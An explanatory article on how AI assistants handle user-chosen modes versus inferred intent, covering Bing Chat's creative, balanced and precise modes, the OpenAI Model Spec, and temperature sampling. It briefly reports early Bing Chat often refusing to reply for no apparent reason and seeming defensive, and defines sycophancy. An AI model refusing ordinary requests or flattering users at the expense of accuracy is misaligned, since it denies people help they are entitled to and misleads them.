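# User-selected modes and inferred intent in AI assistants

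## What are modes, and what does it mean to infer intent?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Users leave much of what they want out of these requests. Companies that build assistants have two broad ways to deal with this, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT. They can let users choose how the assistant should behave, through a menu of modes, a slider or a list of personalities. Or they can train the assistant to infer what each user wants from the request and its context.

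A user who writes "tell me about the trial of Captain Hale" may want an account of a real officer's court-martial or a courtroom story about a fictional captain, and the wording doesn't make clear which.

Suppose the assistant has a switch with two positions, "creative" and "precise", that determines how it interprets a request. The user set it to creative last week while writing a short story, so the assistant responds to the eight words with a scene in which a captain refuses to speak in a crowded courtroom. If the switch were set to precise, the assistant would respond to the same words by trying to give a historical account, with dates if it could find them. If the product worked well, the assistant would say so if it couldn't.

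Without the switch, the assistant has only the eight words and whatever came before them. History is the better guess if the user has spent the past hour on eighteenth-century naval discipline, and a story is the better guess if they have been plotting a novel. If the conversation has just begun, the assistant has to ask or fall back on a default assumption. A user who wanted a story will notice at once if they get history, but a user who wanted history may not notice that a plausible answer is invented, and may repeat it to others. This second error is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that the assistant presents as fact.

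The creative/precise switch is a mode, meaning a named setting that stays on until someone changes it and makes the assistant treat the same request differently. Modes are much older than AI, and caps lock is a familiar example. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox's PARC laboratory who strongly disliked modes, defined one as a state of the interface that lasts for a while, belongs to no particular object and only affects how the user's input is interpreted. Modes save users from repeating themselves, but they can also cause mode errors, which are mistakes people make when they think the system is in one mode and it is actually in another.

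Stated intent is what users say they want, through a control or in words. Inferred intent is what the system concludes they want, from the request, the conversation or stored history. A user who types "Write me a short story about the trial of Captain Hale" has stated their intent without using a mode. So if a company removes its modes, the assistant doesn't have to guess everything, because users can still type what they want, though they now have to think of doing so.

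A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, and an override is a control that lets users replace the system's choice with their own. ChatGPT, for example, lets users choose among reply styles called personalities, with a standard style as the default. According to OpenAI, a change of personality applies to every chat, including those already started. But a saved memory that the user prefers serious replies, or an instruction in the conversation, can tone down a playful personality. The menu therefore shows only one of several influences on the reply style, the user's selection.

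### What a control can change

A label on a menu tells users little about what happens behind it. At least five different things can.

The narrowest is word sampling. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one. Temperature is a number that sets how strongly the draw favours the most probable pieces. A higher temperature might make Captain Hale's speech in his own defence less predictable, but it doesn't specify whether Hale should be real.

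A control can also change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users normally don't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes these instructions as guidelines that last throughout a conversation and take precedence over what the user types. A creative mode may be just an extra paragraph in the system prompt that tells the model to invent freely. The paper places style settings and preset personas mostly at the bottom of the hierarchy of instructions, below rules that users can't see or edit, so users choose a mode within limits that someone else has set.

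The control can instead swap the model itself, so that "creative" and "precise" are two systems with different knowledge and faults. In some products, a component called a router decides which model handles a request, or how much reasoning the request gets. A related setting, the effort level, controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. With more effort, an assistant might check whether any Captain Hale ever stood trial instead of giving the first plausible account.

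Finally, a control can change what content the assistant will produce. Companies often do this through the system prompt, which makes it hard to separate from tone. Neumann and colleagues give the example of Claude, whose system prompt at first permitted creative writing on sexual or violent themes, under conditions, but within months prohibited graphic versions outright. xAI repeatedly edited the system prompt of its assistant, Grok, in one week of July 2025. It deleted a line that allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, added a similar line three days later, and then removed an instruction that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and allowed vulgarity. A company can make changes like these by editing the prompt's text, without training a new model.

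A single label such as "creative" could cover all five changes: a higher temperature, a new system prompt, another model, less effort and looser content rules. A user who picks it for livelier prose may also get less accurate answers, and can't tell that from the label. Combining the changes also complicates research on modes, because an experiment showing that creative mode is less accurate doesn't show which change was responsible.

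Some recent controls are much narrower. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can set each to more, less or default. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes them as adjusting style without changing the assistant's capabilities. Users can more easily understand what they are choosing with controls this narrow, but the assistant can't use an emoji setting to determine whether Captain Hale is supposed to be real.

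### From stated to inferred

The distinction between stating and inferring intent is less sharp than the two versions of the Hale example suggest. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) examines this distinction in 198 interactive AI systems from research papers published between January 2016 and August 2026. It sorts the systems by six properties of the intent each one acts on: how concrete it is, what it leaves open, how firmly the user holds it, how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, and how long the system keeps acting on it.

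At the explicit end of their directness dimension, a system can read the user's intent from the expression itself, such as a stated request, a slider setting or a gesture pointing at an object. At the implicit end, the system has to work out a substantial part of what the user wants. Rough sketches and examples fall partway towards the implicit end. The most implicit expressions are traces of behaviour that the user never addressed to the system, such as logs of computer use. The Hale request falls somewhere in the middle because its topic is explicit but its genre is not.

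How long intent lasts is separate from how directly the user expresses it, though people often confuse the two. A mode is both stated and lasting, but intent can have either property without the other.

| | For this request | For later requests too |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "Write it as a story", typed in the message | A creative mode or a standing instruction |
| Inferred | A guess from the wording | A profile that the system builds from past chats |

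A lasting inference (bottom right cell) behaves rather like a mode that the user did not choose and may not know about. An instruction given early in a long conversation (top left cell) can lose influence as newer text accumulates, a pattern that Ram and colleagues call fading intent.

Their treatment of what a request leaves open is even more useful, because it distinguishes three reasons a user may not have specified something. One user may not care whether the Hale answer is fact or fiction, so the assistant can pick a reasonable default and let the user edit. Another has a definite answer in mind but failed to convey it, so the assistant should offer its reading and invite correction. A third has not decided, and may know only after seeing a paragraph of each. All three could send the same eight-word request, and as Ram and colleagues point out, a wrong inference looks the same as a correct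 one if the system never asks.

Most of the systems in their review commit to one way of resolving such gaps and keep to it when the user's needs change. That proportion may not hold for general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, although the review's vocabulary applies to them more readily. The sample consists of research systems for open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, and excludes systems that accept only fixed commands. Two of the researchers independently coded 50 of the papers and then split the rest. They coded what each system assumes about its users, because they could not tell from a paper what the users actually wanted.

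A commercial product needs a rule for when inference may override a default, and OpenAI publishes one in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes defaults that a contextual cue can override from defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is in the second group. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to say so, because that keeps the shift visible. Under this rule, a chatty user might get a chatty account of Hale's trial without asking for one, but would have to ask explicitly for an account that slants the facts.

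OpenAI also argues that models should have defaults, because even a capable model would be impractical and harder for people to predict if it had to reason from first principles every time about what a user wants. For example, someone who asks for code may want a patient explanation or just a program that runs.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and gave inference more prominence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand intentions as well as interpret specific instructions. A new part covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the revision warning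 that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user dictates an angry email, the model may mention that the user might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that their philosophy was similar and the two kinds of override were unchanged. The revision describes OpenAI's aims, and the company says its models do not yet fully behave this way.

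### Task, person and purpose

"Inferring intent" is also a loose phrase for three different guesses, which draw on much the same evidence and go wrong in different ways.

An assistant has to guess about the task when it decides whether the Hale request calls for history or a story. It also guesses about the task in OpenAI's example, where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Context helps with these guesses, though it can mislead. The 2025 Model Spec advised models that could not tell a follow-up question from a change of subject to lean towards assuming that the earlier conversation still applied. That assumption would be wrong for a novelist who breaks off to ask about a real Captain Hale. On the task, at least, the user is the best authority and has every reason to be frank, so a mode or a short question can usually settle what the user wants done.

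A guess about the person concerns age, expertise or beliefs. A schoolchild, a naval historian and a descendant convinced of Hale's innocence could all send the same eight words. Adjusting the vocabulary for the child seems harmless and probably helpful, but adjusting the verdict for the descendant would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Guesses about the person can also change what the assistant permits, since the Model Spec lets some of OpenAI's rules vary with user characteristics such as age. Few people would consider these characteristics part of their intent, and a creative/precise switch does not specify them.

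To infer purpose, the assistant guesses whether the user means harm. Suppose the user adds that Hale stood trial for poisoning his first mate, and asks exactly how he prepared the poison. The user might be writing history or fiction, and either could be innocent or a cover for harm. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what they intend or how they will later use an answer. Its general policy is to assume good intentions, so a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company gets one without having to justify the venture. OpenAI firmly prohibits help in the worst cases, whatever the user's purpose.

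Stated intent is much weaker evidence about a user's purpose than about the task, because someone who wants a story has no motive to select "history", while someone who wants a poison recipe has an obvious motive to select "fiction". A mode can establish what kind of text the user wants without helping the assistant judge whether the request is harmful. An assistant that treats a creative setting as proof of a harmless purpose has confused its guess about the task with its guess about the purpose, which is easy to do because the fictional frame bears on both.

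### Four grounds for comparison

Neither design is better by definition, and a fair comparison has to consider user error, truthfulness and misuse. Users can forget a setting they chose, or fail to notice a guess the system made for them. Truthfulness has to be judged separately, because an assistant can do just what the user wanted and still state falsehoods about Captain Hale, perhaps because the user wanted to hear them. People seeking harmful material can misuse either design, by selecting a permissive setting or by supplying context that leads the assistant to interpret their request generously.

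Testing and supervision are also a burden, mostly for the company and outside evaluators. Each added control multiplies the number of configurations, which are complete combinations of model, mode, effort level, personality and other settings. ChatGPT's four style characteristics, with three positions each, allow 81 combinations before the user picks a personality. When an assistant infers intent instead, its behaviour still varies, because it can change with anything in the conversation or stored history, and testers have no list of settings to work through.

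## What happened to Bing Chat's creative, balanced and precise modes?

Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, let users choose between "Creative", "Balanced" and "Precise" modes. This switch was almost the same as the one in the Captain Hale example, but with a third position in the middle. Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in November 2023 and removed the switch during 2024.

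Microsoft added the mode selector while it was still trying to control the chatbot's behaviour. In very long conversations Bing Chat could become repetitive or unhelpful, or drift from its intended tone, according to Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing*. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Microsoft had limited the number of replies per conversation and their length, and had since relaxed some of its restrictions. On 28 February Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of web services, announced a new version with the three modes. He said it would hallucinate less and would much less often refuse to reply for no apparent reason. Microsoft said separately that it had corrected behaviour that made the chatbot seem defensive or adversarial, and that it still stopped conversations after six exchanges. Because the modes arrived alongside these changes, it's hard to say how much they helped.

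### What each mode changed

Microsoft called the modes "chat tones" and described them mostly by the length of their answers. Precise gave shorter answers with more focus on search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell in between. Microsoft said it wanted to let users decide what kind of chat suited them. The interface turned purple, blue or green depending on the mode, which may have helped people notice when they were in the wrong one.

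Parakhin gave a fuller explanation in March, and Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) presented it alongside the descriptions on the Bing Chat screen. He recommended Balanced for common tasks such as search, and for maximum speed. He said Creative was for generating new content and was slower, while Precise was the most factual and kept conjecture to a minimum. The on-screen descriptions covered accuracy and imagination but not speed, so users could not have learned from them that Creative was slower.

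Gizmodo's reporter tried the same prompts in different modes. When asked for its opinion of bears, the chatbot in Precise mode said it had no personal opinions and gave a few facts. In the other two modes it called bears fascinating, and in Creative it also discussed the Chicago Bears football team. Less predictably, when asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, it wrote a short one in Precise but gave only outlines in Creative and Balanced. These were single attempts, so chance may explain some of the differences.

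Much less is known about what each mode changed inside the system. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) state in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* that all three modes used the same model and the same search results. They take this from other sources, since they had no access to the system. According to Microsoft, each request gave the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for a system prompt. The modes could have worked by changing the metaprompt, which would fit what Gizmodo saw, but Microsoft's list doesn't mention the modes.

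Microsoft does not appear to have published the modes' sampling settings. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, a 2024 comparison of five chatbots including Copilot, notes that the products probably used different sampling settings and that the companies had not disclosed them. Creative may have run at a higher temperature than Precise, but that is a guess. The difference in speed is not clear evidence that the modes used different models, because longer replies take more time with any model.

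### How many people used them

The only usage figures come from a November 2023 post by Parakhin, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). He estimated that "maybe 60-70% of the people" used Balanced and about 15% each used Creative and Precise. The site's reporter had expected Creative to be more popular than Precise because of Creative's link with image generation.

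These figures don't show that users preferred Balanced, because, as Parakhin pointed out, it was both the default and the fastest mode. Some of its users may have compared all three modes and liked it best, while others may never have noticed the menu or may have just wanted a quick answer, and the total doesn't separate these groups. The roughly 30% outside Balanced are a little more informative, since they had to leave the default at some point. But a user who picked Creative once for a poem and then forgot about it would count the same as one who chose it deliberately every day.

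### Was Precise more accurate?

Few studies have compared the modes directly. In the most useful one, Liu and colleagues asked each mode 180 questions in Japanese between July and September 2023, on whether each of 30 popular dietary supplements was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and hypertension. Two physicians first rated each supplement as "effective", "uncertain" or "ineffective" for each condition, based on evidence in reports from Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition. They then classified the chatbot's answers in the same way and counted an answer as accurate if it matched their rating.

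| Share of 180 answers | Creative | Balanced | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement effective | 29.4% | 47.8% | 45.0% |
| Evidence uncertain | 47.2% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Supplement ineffective | 23.3% | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Matched the physicians' judgement | 36.1% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

All three modes did badly, and Precise was no more accurate than the others. Creative led by eight questions out of 180, and the P value of 0.59 means that gaps at least this large would be common even if the modes were equally accurate. The ranking also changed with the medical condition. Precise did best on constipation, Balanced on hypertension and Creative on cancer, but each mode was tested on only 30 questions per condition.

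The modes did differ in the kind of mistake they made. The physicians judged only three of the 180 pairings effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for hypertension. So nearly every answer that endorsed a supplement was wrong. Precise endorsed supplements 81 times, so at least 78 of its endorsements were false, compared with at least 50 of Creative's. In most of its other errors, Creative mixed up "uncertain" and "ineffective", which seems less likely to persuade someone to buy a useless product. Precise, which Parakhin called the most factual mode, therefore did worse on this measure than Creative, which was meant for generating new content.

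These results do not establish that Creative was generally the safer choice for facts, because Liu and colleagues asked each question only once per mode, about a subject on which the web has a lot of bad information. About 73% of the chatbot's citations, across all modes, led to unverified sources such as blogs, sales sites and social media. In 54 of the 540 answers, at least one cited page did not support the claim attached to it. If the modes shared their search results, choosing Precise would have done little to protect users from poor sources.

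Other researchers often chose Precise and left it on, so their results can't show whether it was better than the other modes. In June 2023, Ramnani, Bhalla and Bassi tested Precise and the free version of ChatGPT on practice questions for an Indian medical entrance exam (*A Comparative Study of ChatGPT and BingAI*, 2024). Precise answered 325 of 387 questions correctly and ChatGPT answered 253. But the two products ran on different models, and Bing could search the web. The researchers also dropped questions that either chatbot failed to answer, and Bing had left around three dozen unanswered. *Efficacy of AI Chats to Determine an Emergency* and *The Use of Generative AI for Scientific Literature Searches for Systematic Reviews* also describe tests that used Bing only in Precise mode.

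There may be another difference between the modes, but the evidence conflicts. In the 2024 study of social judgement, Precise tended not to commit to a single answer option, whereas Creative hedged most on supplements. With so little evidence, and models that Microsoft has long since replaced, the fairest summary is that no one has shown Precise to be more accurate than the other modes.

### How the modes disappeared

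Microsoft removed the modes gradually and with little explanation. In March 2024 it told administrators of the version for organisations that it would replace the style selector with a settings toggle, where users could still choose a style. It said it was doing this to simplify the interface, and planned to finish by early May (Microsoft, 2024).

By 19 May some users could find only Balanced. In a support thread, *Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"* (2024), a volunteer adviser treated this as a fault and suggested resetting Microsoft's Edge browser. One user reported that the reset worked, but according to a reply five days later, it had worked only for a while. In July, in *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, _DebNotFound_ (2024) described losing the modes on phone and computer. Changing the region to the United States brought them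 back, but only on the phone. Paying customers lost the modes too. In *Conversation Styles Missing*, BrittneyRobertson (2024) wrote that a group of users testing the Microsoft 365 version had all noticed the change on the same Friday.

The usual explanation for the removal comes from a user called martings, who passed on a message from Microsoft support in a reply to DebNotFound. The message said that the company had removed the selector "to limit the cognitive overhead of model selection on the end-user". In other words, Microsoft wanted Copilot to choose so that users didn't have to. Another user then copied the message into BrittneyRobertson's thread, so the two posts are not independent evidence. Microsoft does not seem to have announced the removal or this reason publicly. The nearest official statement is the notice to administrators, which was about tidying the interface and still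 promised users a choice. The support message also describes the choice of style as a choice of model, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim that the modes used the same model.

Sparing users the effort of choosing is a plausible reason for removing the menu, but not a very strong one. Most people were already on the default and could ignore the menu, so removing it saved them little effort. The roughly three in ten who had used another mode lost that choice.

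Some of those users were unhappy. DebNotFound had relied on Precise for mathematics, physics and programming, and expected errors or wrong answers without it. A paying user complained that Copilot now chose the creative style when they wanted the precise one. Windows Central's *The new Copilot AI experience makes it difficult for Microsoft* quotes a user who, after a later redesign, listed the missing modes among several lost features. The supplement results suggest that people who valued Precise for its accuracy may have lost less than they thought.

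*How to get precise conversation style in copilot* describes how its writer had built their work around Precise, partly for its accuracy and partly because it accepted up to 8,000 characters of input. This is a single unconfirmed report. If it is right, a menu that Microsoft described in terms of tone also controlled how much text users could submit, so those who needed more space had to choose their tone accordingly.

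martings also offered a workaround, which was to include the words "creative", "balanced" or "precise" in the request. According to martings this was equivalent to using the old selector, but the post gives no evidence for that. Typing "precise" could well make a reply shorter and plainer. It could not raise an input limit, and it would change the model or the sampling only if Microsoft had built Copilot to respond to the word in that way.

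Copilot was already inferring some of what users wanted while the modes still existed. Microsoft explained in February 2024 that when the system detected that a user wanted creative content, for example because a prompt began "write me a …", it would usually produce that content. It could also fill in details when a prompt was ambiguous. Once the selector was removed, Copilot had to rely on this kind of guesswork.

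### What Copilot offers in late 2026

Microsoft later gave users new menus, mostly for choosing how long Copilot thinks and which model it uses. In December 2025, about eighteen months after dropping the creative, balanced and precise modes, it added a selector to the Microsoft 365 version with three options: Quick response, Think deeper and Auto, which lets Copilot decide how long to think (Microsoft, 2025). Auto was the default, and a user's choice carried over from one chat to the next.

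The consumer version had a similar list, with a study mode and a search mode added, and Microsoft said that a selected mode stayed on until the user disabled it. Its Smart mode chose automatically whether to answer quickly or think for longer. Early in 2026, some users found that Quick response had vanished, which led to much the same argument as in 2024. Fernandez (2026), in *Quick Response Mode Missing in Copilot*, complained that the app was now making its own decisions about her projects. A forum moderator from Microsoft replied that Smart mode was designed to choose automatically, and suggested typing instructions such as "Keep it short and direct".

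Microsoft also experimented with a style called "real talk", which it introduced in *Human centered AI* (2025) as a way to challenge the user's assumptions with care. By March 2026 it had withdrawn the style. It told the news site that published *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026) that the style had always been an experiment and that it would apply the lessons across Copilot. But one user, Round Cat Rawlins, argued in *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot* (2026) that ordinary Copilot could not replicate the style's honesty about uncertainty or its willingness to push back.

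The menus kept changing through 2026. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names* reports that in July the names of OpenAI's models disappeared from the picker for some users of the Microsoft 365 version, leaving mainly Auto, Quick Response and Think Deeper, but that the names returned for at least some of them a day later. In August Microsoft began merging the consumer and Microsoft 365 apps. It also added Light, Medium and High effort levels to Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out longer tasks, according to DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026). By October users could choose between named OpenAI and Anthropic models in Word, Excel and PowerPoint as well as in chat, according to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026).

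None of these controls is a creative or precise mode, and the closest replacement is written instructions. People with work or school accounts can save standing instructions for how Copilot should respond, such as Microsoft's example of using bullet points in meeting summaries. Microsoft (2026) has since added instructions that apply only within one project, which it planned to bring to Copilot's chat in November. A user who misses Precise could therefore write "be brief and don't speculate" once and have it apply to later chats. The instruction would last as the old mode did, but the user now has to work out what they wanted from Precise and put it into words.

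## What does a temperature control do, and why are developers removing it?

When Microsoft removed Bing's modes, people who missed Precise had to describe what they wanted in words. Programmers have since faced a similar change with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Most chatbot users never see this setting because it is part of the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Programmers often lowered it for factual work and raised it for creative work. In 2026 Anthropic and Google began releasing models that no longer respond to it.

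### From scores to probabilities

A language model's probabilities for the next word start out as scores. (Whole words are easier to follow here than pieces of words.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature, written T, comes in just before that, when the software divides every score by it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give the standard formula:

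pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i and pᵢ is its probability. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum on the right runs over all possible words.

Suppose a model has written "Captain Hale commanded the" and only three ships could come next: *Resolute* with a score of 2, *Juno* with 1 and *Mermaid* with 0. At T = 1, dividing by T leaves the scores unchanged. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of *Resolute* is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 67%. At T = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and that probability rises to about 87%. At T = 2 the scores halve, and it falls to about 51%.

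| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Resolute* | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| *Juno* | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| *Mermaid* | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Temperature changes the gaps between the words' shares but never their ranking. As T approaches zero, the top word's share approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so software usually just picks the top word every time at that setting. At very high temperatures, each ship's share approaches a third.

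The differences grow quickly over a sentence. If the same odds applied to ten words in a row, the model would pick the top word all ten times in about 24% of attempts at T = 0.5, but in fewer than 2% at T = 1.

Two related settings, top_p and top_k, remove unlikely words before the draw. Top_k keeps a fixed number of the most probable words. Top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities together pass a threshold. At T = 1, a top_p of 0.9 would keep *Resolute* and *Juno*, which total 91%, and drop *Mermaid*. Anthropic and Google withdrew these settings along with temperature.

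Now suppose that the user wants historical fact and the real Hale commanded the *Juno*, so the model's most likely word is false. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the false answer from 67% to 87% and roughly halves the chance of the true one. The user gets the same mistake more often, and may take the consistency as a sign that the answer is right. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study of AI for industrial maintenance and planning, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) write that a lower temperature makes output more repeatable but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. They therefore did not count it as a way to reduce hallucinations.

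If the user wants a story, any of the three ships will do, and a higher temperature gives more varied stories. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities can be spread out because it lacks a piece of knowledge or because several continuations are equally good. A high temperature makes the model more likely to invent facts in the first case and is harmless in the second. A fixed setting treats both cases alike, so someone still has to decide whether the request is for history or fiction.

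### Does a lower temperature make answers more accurate?

Whether a lower temperature makes answers more accurate depends on how often the model's top word is right. With the scores above, and assuming the true ship is always one of the top two, T = 0.5 gives more correct answers than T = 1 if the top word is right more than about 39% of the time. A reasonably well-informed model should therefore be slightly more accurate on average at a lower temperature, but less accurate on questions where it is misinformed.

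Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report the largest effects in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They tested five models on three sets of factual questions, running each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model on every set. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

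However, Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly at a temperature of zero, 1,000 for each model and question set. This removed every case like the *Juno*, where the top answer is false and a higher temperature might occasionally produce the true one, so accuracy could only stay level or fall. The experiment shows how easily randomness can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it can't show what a lower temperature would do for a normal mix of questions. The researchers also cite a contrary result from 2024, in which Renze and Guven found that temperatures between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem-solving accuracy.

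Most programmers kept the temperature between 0 and 1, where its effects look smaller. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on medical questions, with the relevant context supplied, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. It scored how closely each answer matched a reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match. Llama-2, Gemma and Mistral stayed within about 0.02 of their scores at temperature 0. Falcon, the weakest of the four, fell from 0.604 to 0.466 on one question set and from 0.454 to 0.385 on the other. All four are old models with about 7 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of how much weak models can vary than of how current assistants behave.

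In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended scientific tasks that called for new ideas, in fields from quantum physics to social science, and collected ten short answers to each. They called an answer a "defective hallucination" if it contained factual or logical errors and had no innovative or practical value. An "intelligent hallucination" departed from established fact but scored well for originality and value and was at least moderately feasible. Other AI models scored the answers, and people checked the classifications.

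The table shows the share of each kind of answer at two temperatures under a strict prompt, which required factual accuracy. It also shows the results at a temperature of 1.0 under a looser prompt, which encouraged innovation.

| Model | Defective, T = 1.0 | Defective, T = 0.4 | Defective, looser prompt | Intelligent, T = 1.0 | Intelligent, T = 0.4 | Intelligent, looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
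| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.7% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Every model produced fewer defective answers at a temperature of 0.4, but the gains were small. In Yang and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-V3 had the largest fall in percentage points, from 3.2% to 1.4%, and GPT-4o-mini had the smallest, from 5.0% to 4.5%, though they name GPT-4o-mini as the model that changed most. Each model gave about 1,000 answers, so GPT-4o-mini's fall amounts to about five answers. Every model also produced fewer useful ideas at the lower temperature.

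A test on a more everyday task found no sign that lowering the temperature reduced errors. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements, and used software to count certain kinds of false claim, such as experience with a technology that did not exist at the time. Without safeguards, the model averaged 2.48 detected errors per résumé at a temperature of 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.0. The counts varied so much between résumés that the apparent improvement at higher temperatures may be chance.

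With all their safeguards on, including written rules against inventing things, the pattern reversed. Errors rose from 0.12 per résumé at temperature zero to 0.24 at 1.0, or from three errors to six across all 25 résumés. Most of the increase came from anachronisms. At 1.0, for example, the model wrote that a bank analyst had used vector databases for semantic search in a job that ended in 2019, though Indukuri and Agrawal date that technology to 2022. They suggest that the model follows written rules less reliably at higher temperatures. That seems plausible, though six errors are weak evidence.

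On this evidence, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 has little effect on accuracy in reasonably capable models. It can have a large effect in weak models or at settings well above 1. The tested models are all much less capable than those of late 2026, and nobody can repeat the tests on a new model whose API does not accept a temperature setting.

### Does a higher temperature make answers more creative?

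Raising the temperature does at least make a model's answers more varied. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA3-8B to design molecules that chemists could synthesise easily, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Software then checked whether each molecule was chemically valid and met the requirement. The molecules became more different from one another as the temperature rose. The success rate improved slightly up to about 1.0, but dropped noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5.

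This was one small model on one task, and variety isn't the same as originality. Fastowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and others in which higher temperatures gave more variation but not necessarily meaningful novelty.

Mohsin and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" in models of this kind. They argue that a model has to choose improbable words to write anything new, and that choosing improbable words also leads it to make things up. They express the trade-off as A + αC = κ, where A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight given to creativity and κ is the model's fixed total capacity. Because κ is fixed, any gain in creativity reduces accuracy. But they assume that κ is fixed and do not test it, so the equation restates their view without supporting it.

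The results from Yang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a fixed total. When they switched from the strict prompt to the looser one, all five models in the table produced more intelligent hallucinations and fewer defective ones. For GPT-4o, the intelligent share rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and the defective share fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, reduced both kinds. The trade-off that programmers saw when they changed the temperature may therefore come partly from the temperature control itself, and rewording the prompt can sometimes avoid it.

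Mohsin and colleagues also conclude that no single configuration suits every task. They recommend low temperatures with strict checking for factual work and high temperatures for creative work. This is a reasonable argument for letting an assistant behave differently on different requests, but it doesn't show that users need a temperature control to make that happen.

### How the control disappeared

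Some models never had a temperature control. Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, out of their temperature test because it did not support the setting. Anthropic restricted its sampling controls in 2025. According to Anthropic, a request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 can set temperature or top_p, but not both.

Google began by strongly recommending, in its November 2025 *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, that programmers leave the temperature at its default of 1.0. Adjusting it had often helped with earlier models, Google said, but Gemini 3's reasoning was optimised for the default. A lower value could make the model repeat itself (looping) or perform worse on complex mathematics and reasoning.

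Google did not explain the mechanism, but the formula suggests one. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, the same phrase often becomes the most probable continuation, and at a low temperature the model is unlikely to choose anything else. A reasoning model may also write thousands of words of reasoning before its reply. The temperature applies to that text too, so a programmer who lowers it to get a plainer answer also changes the reasoning.

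Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. From this version on, including in Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value.

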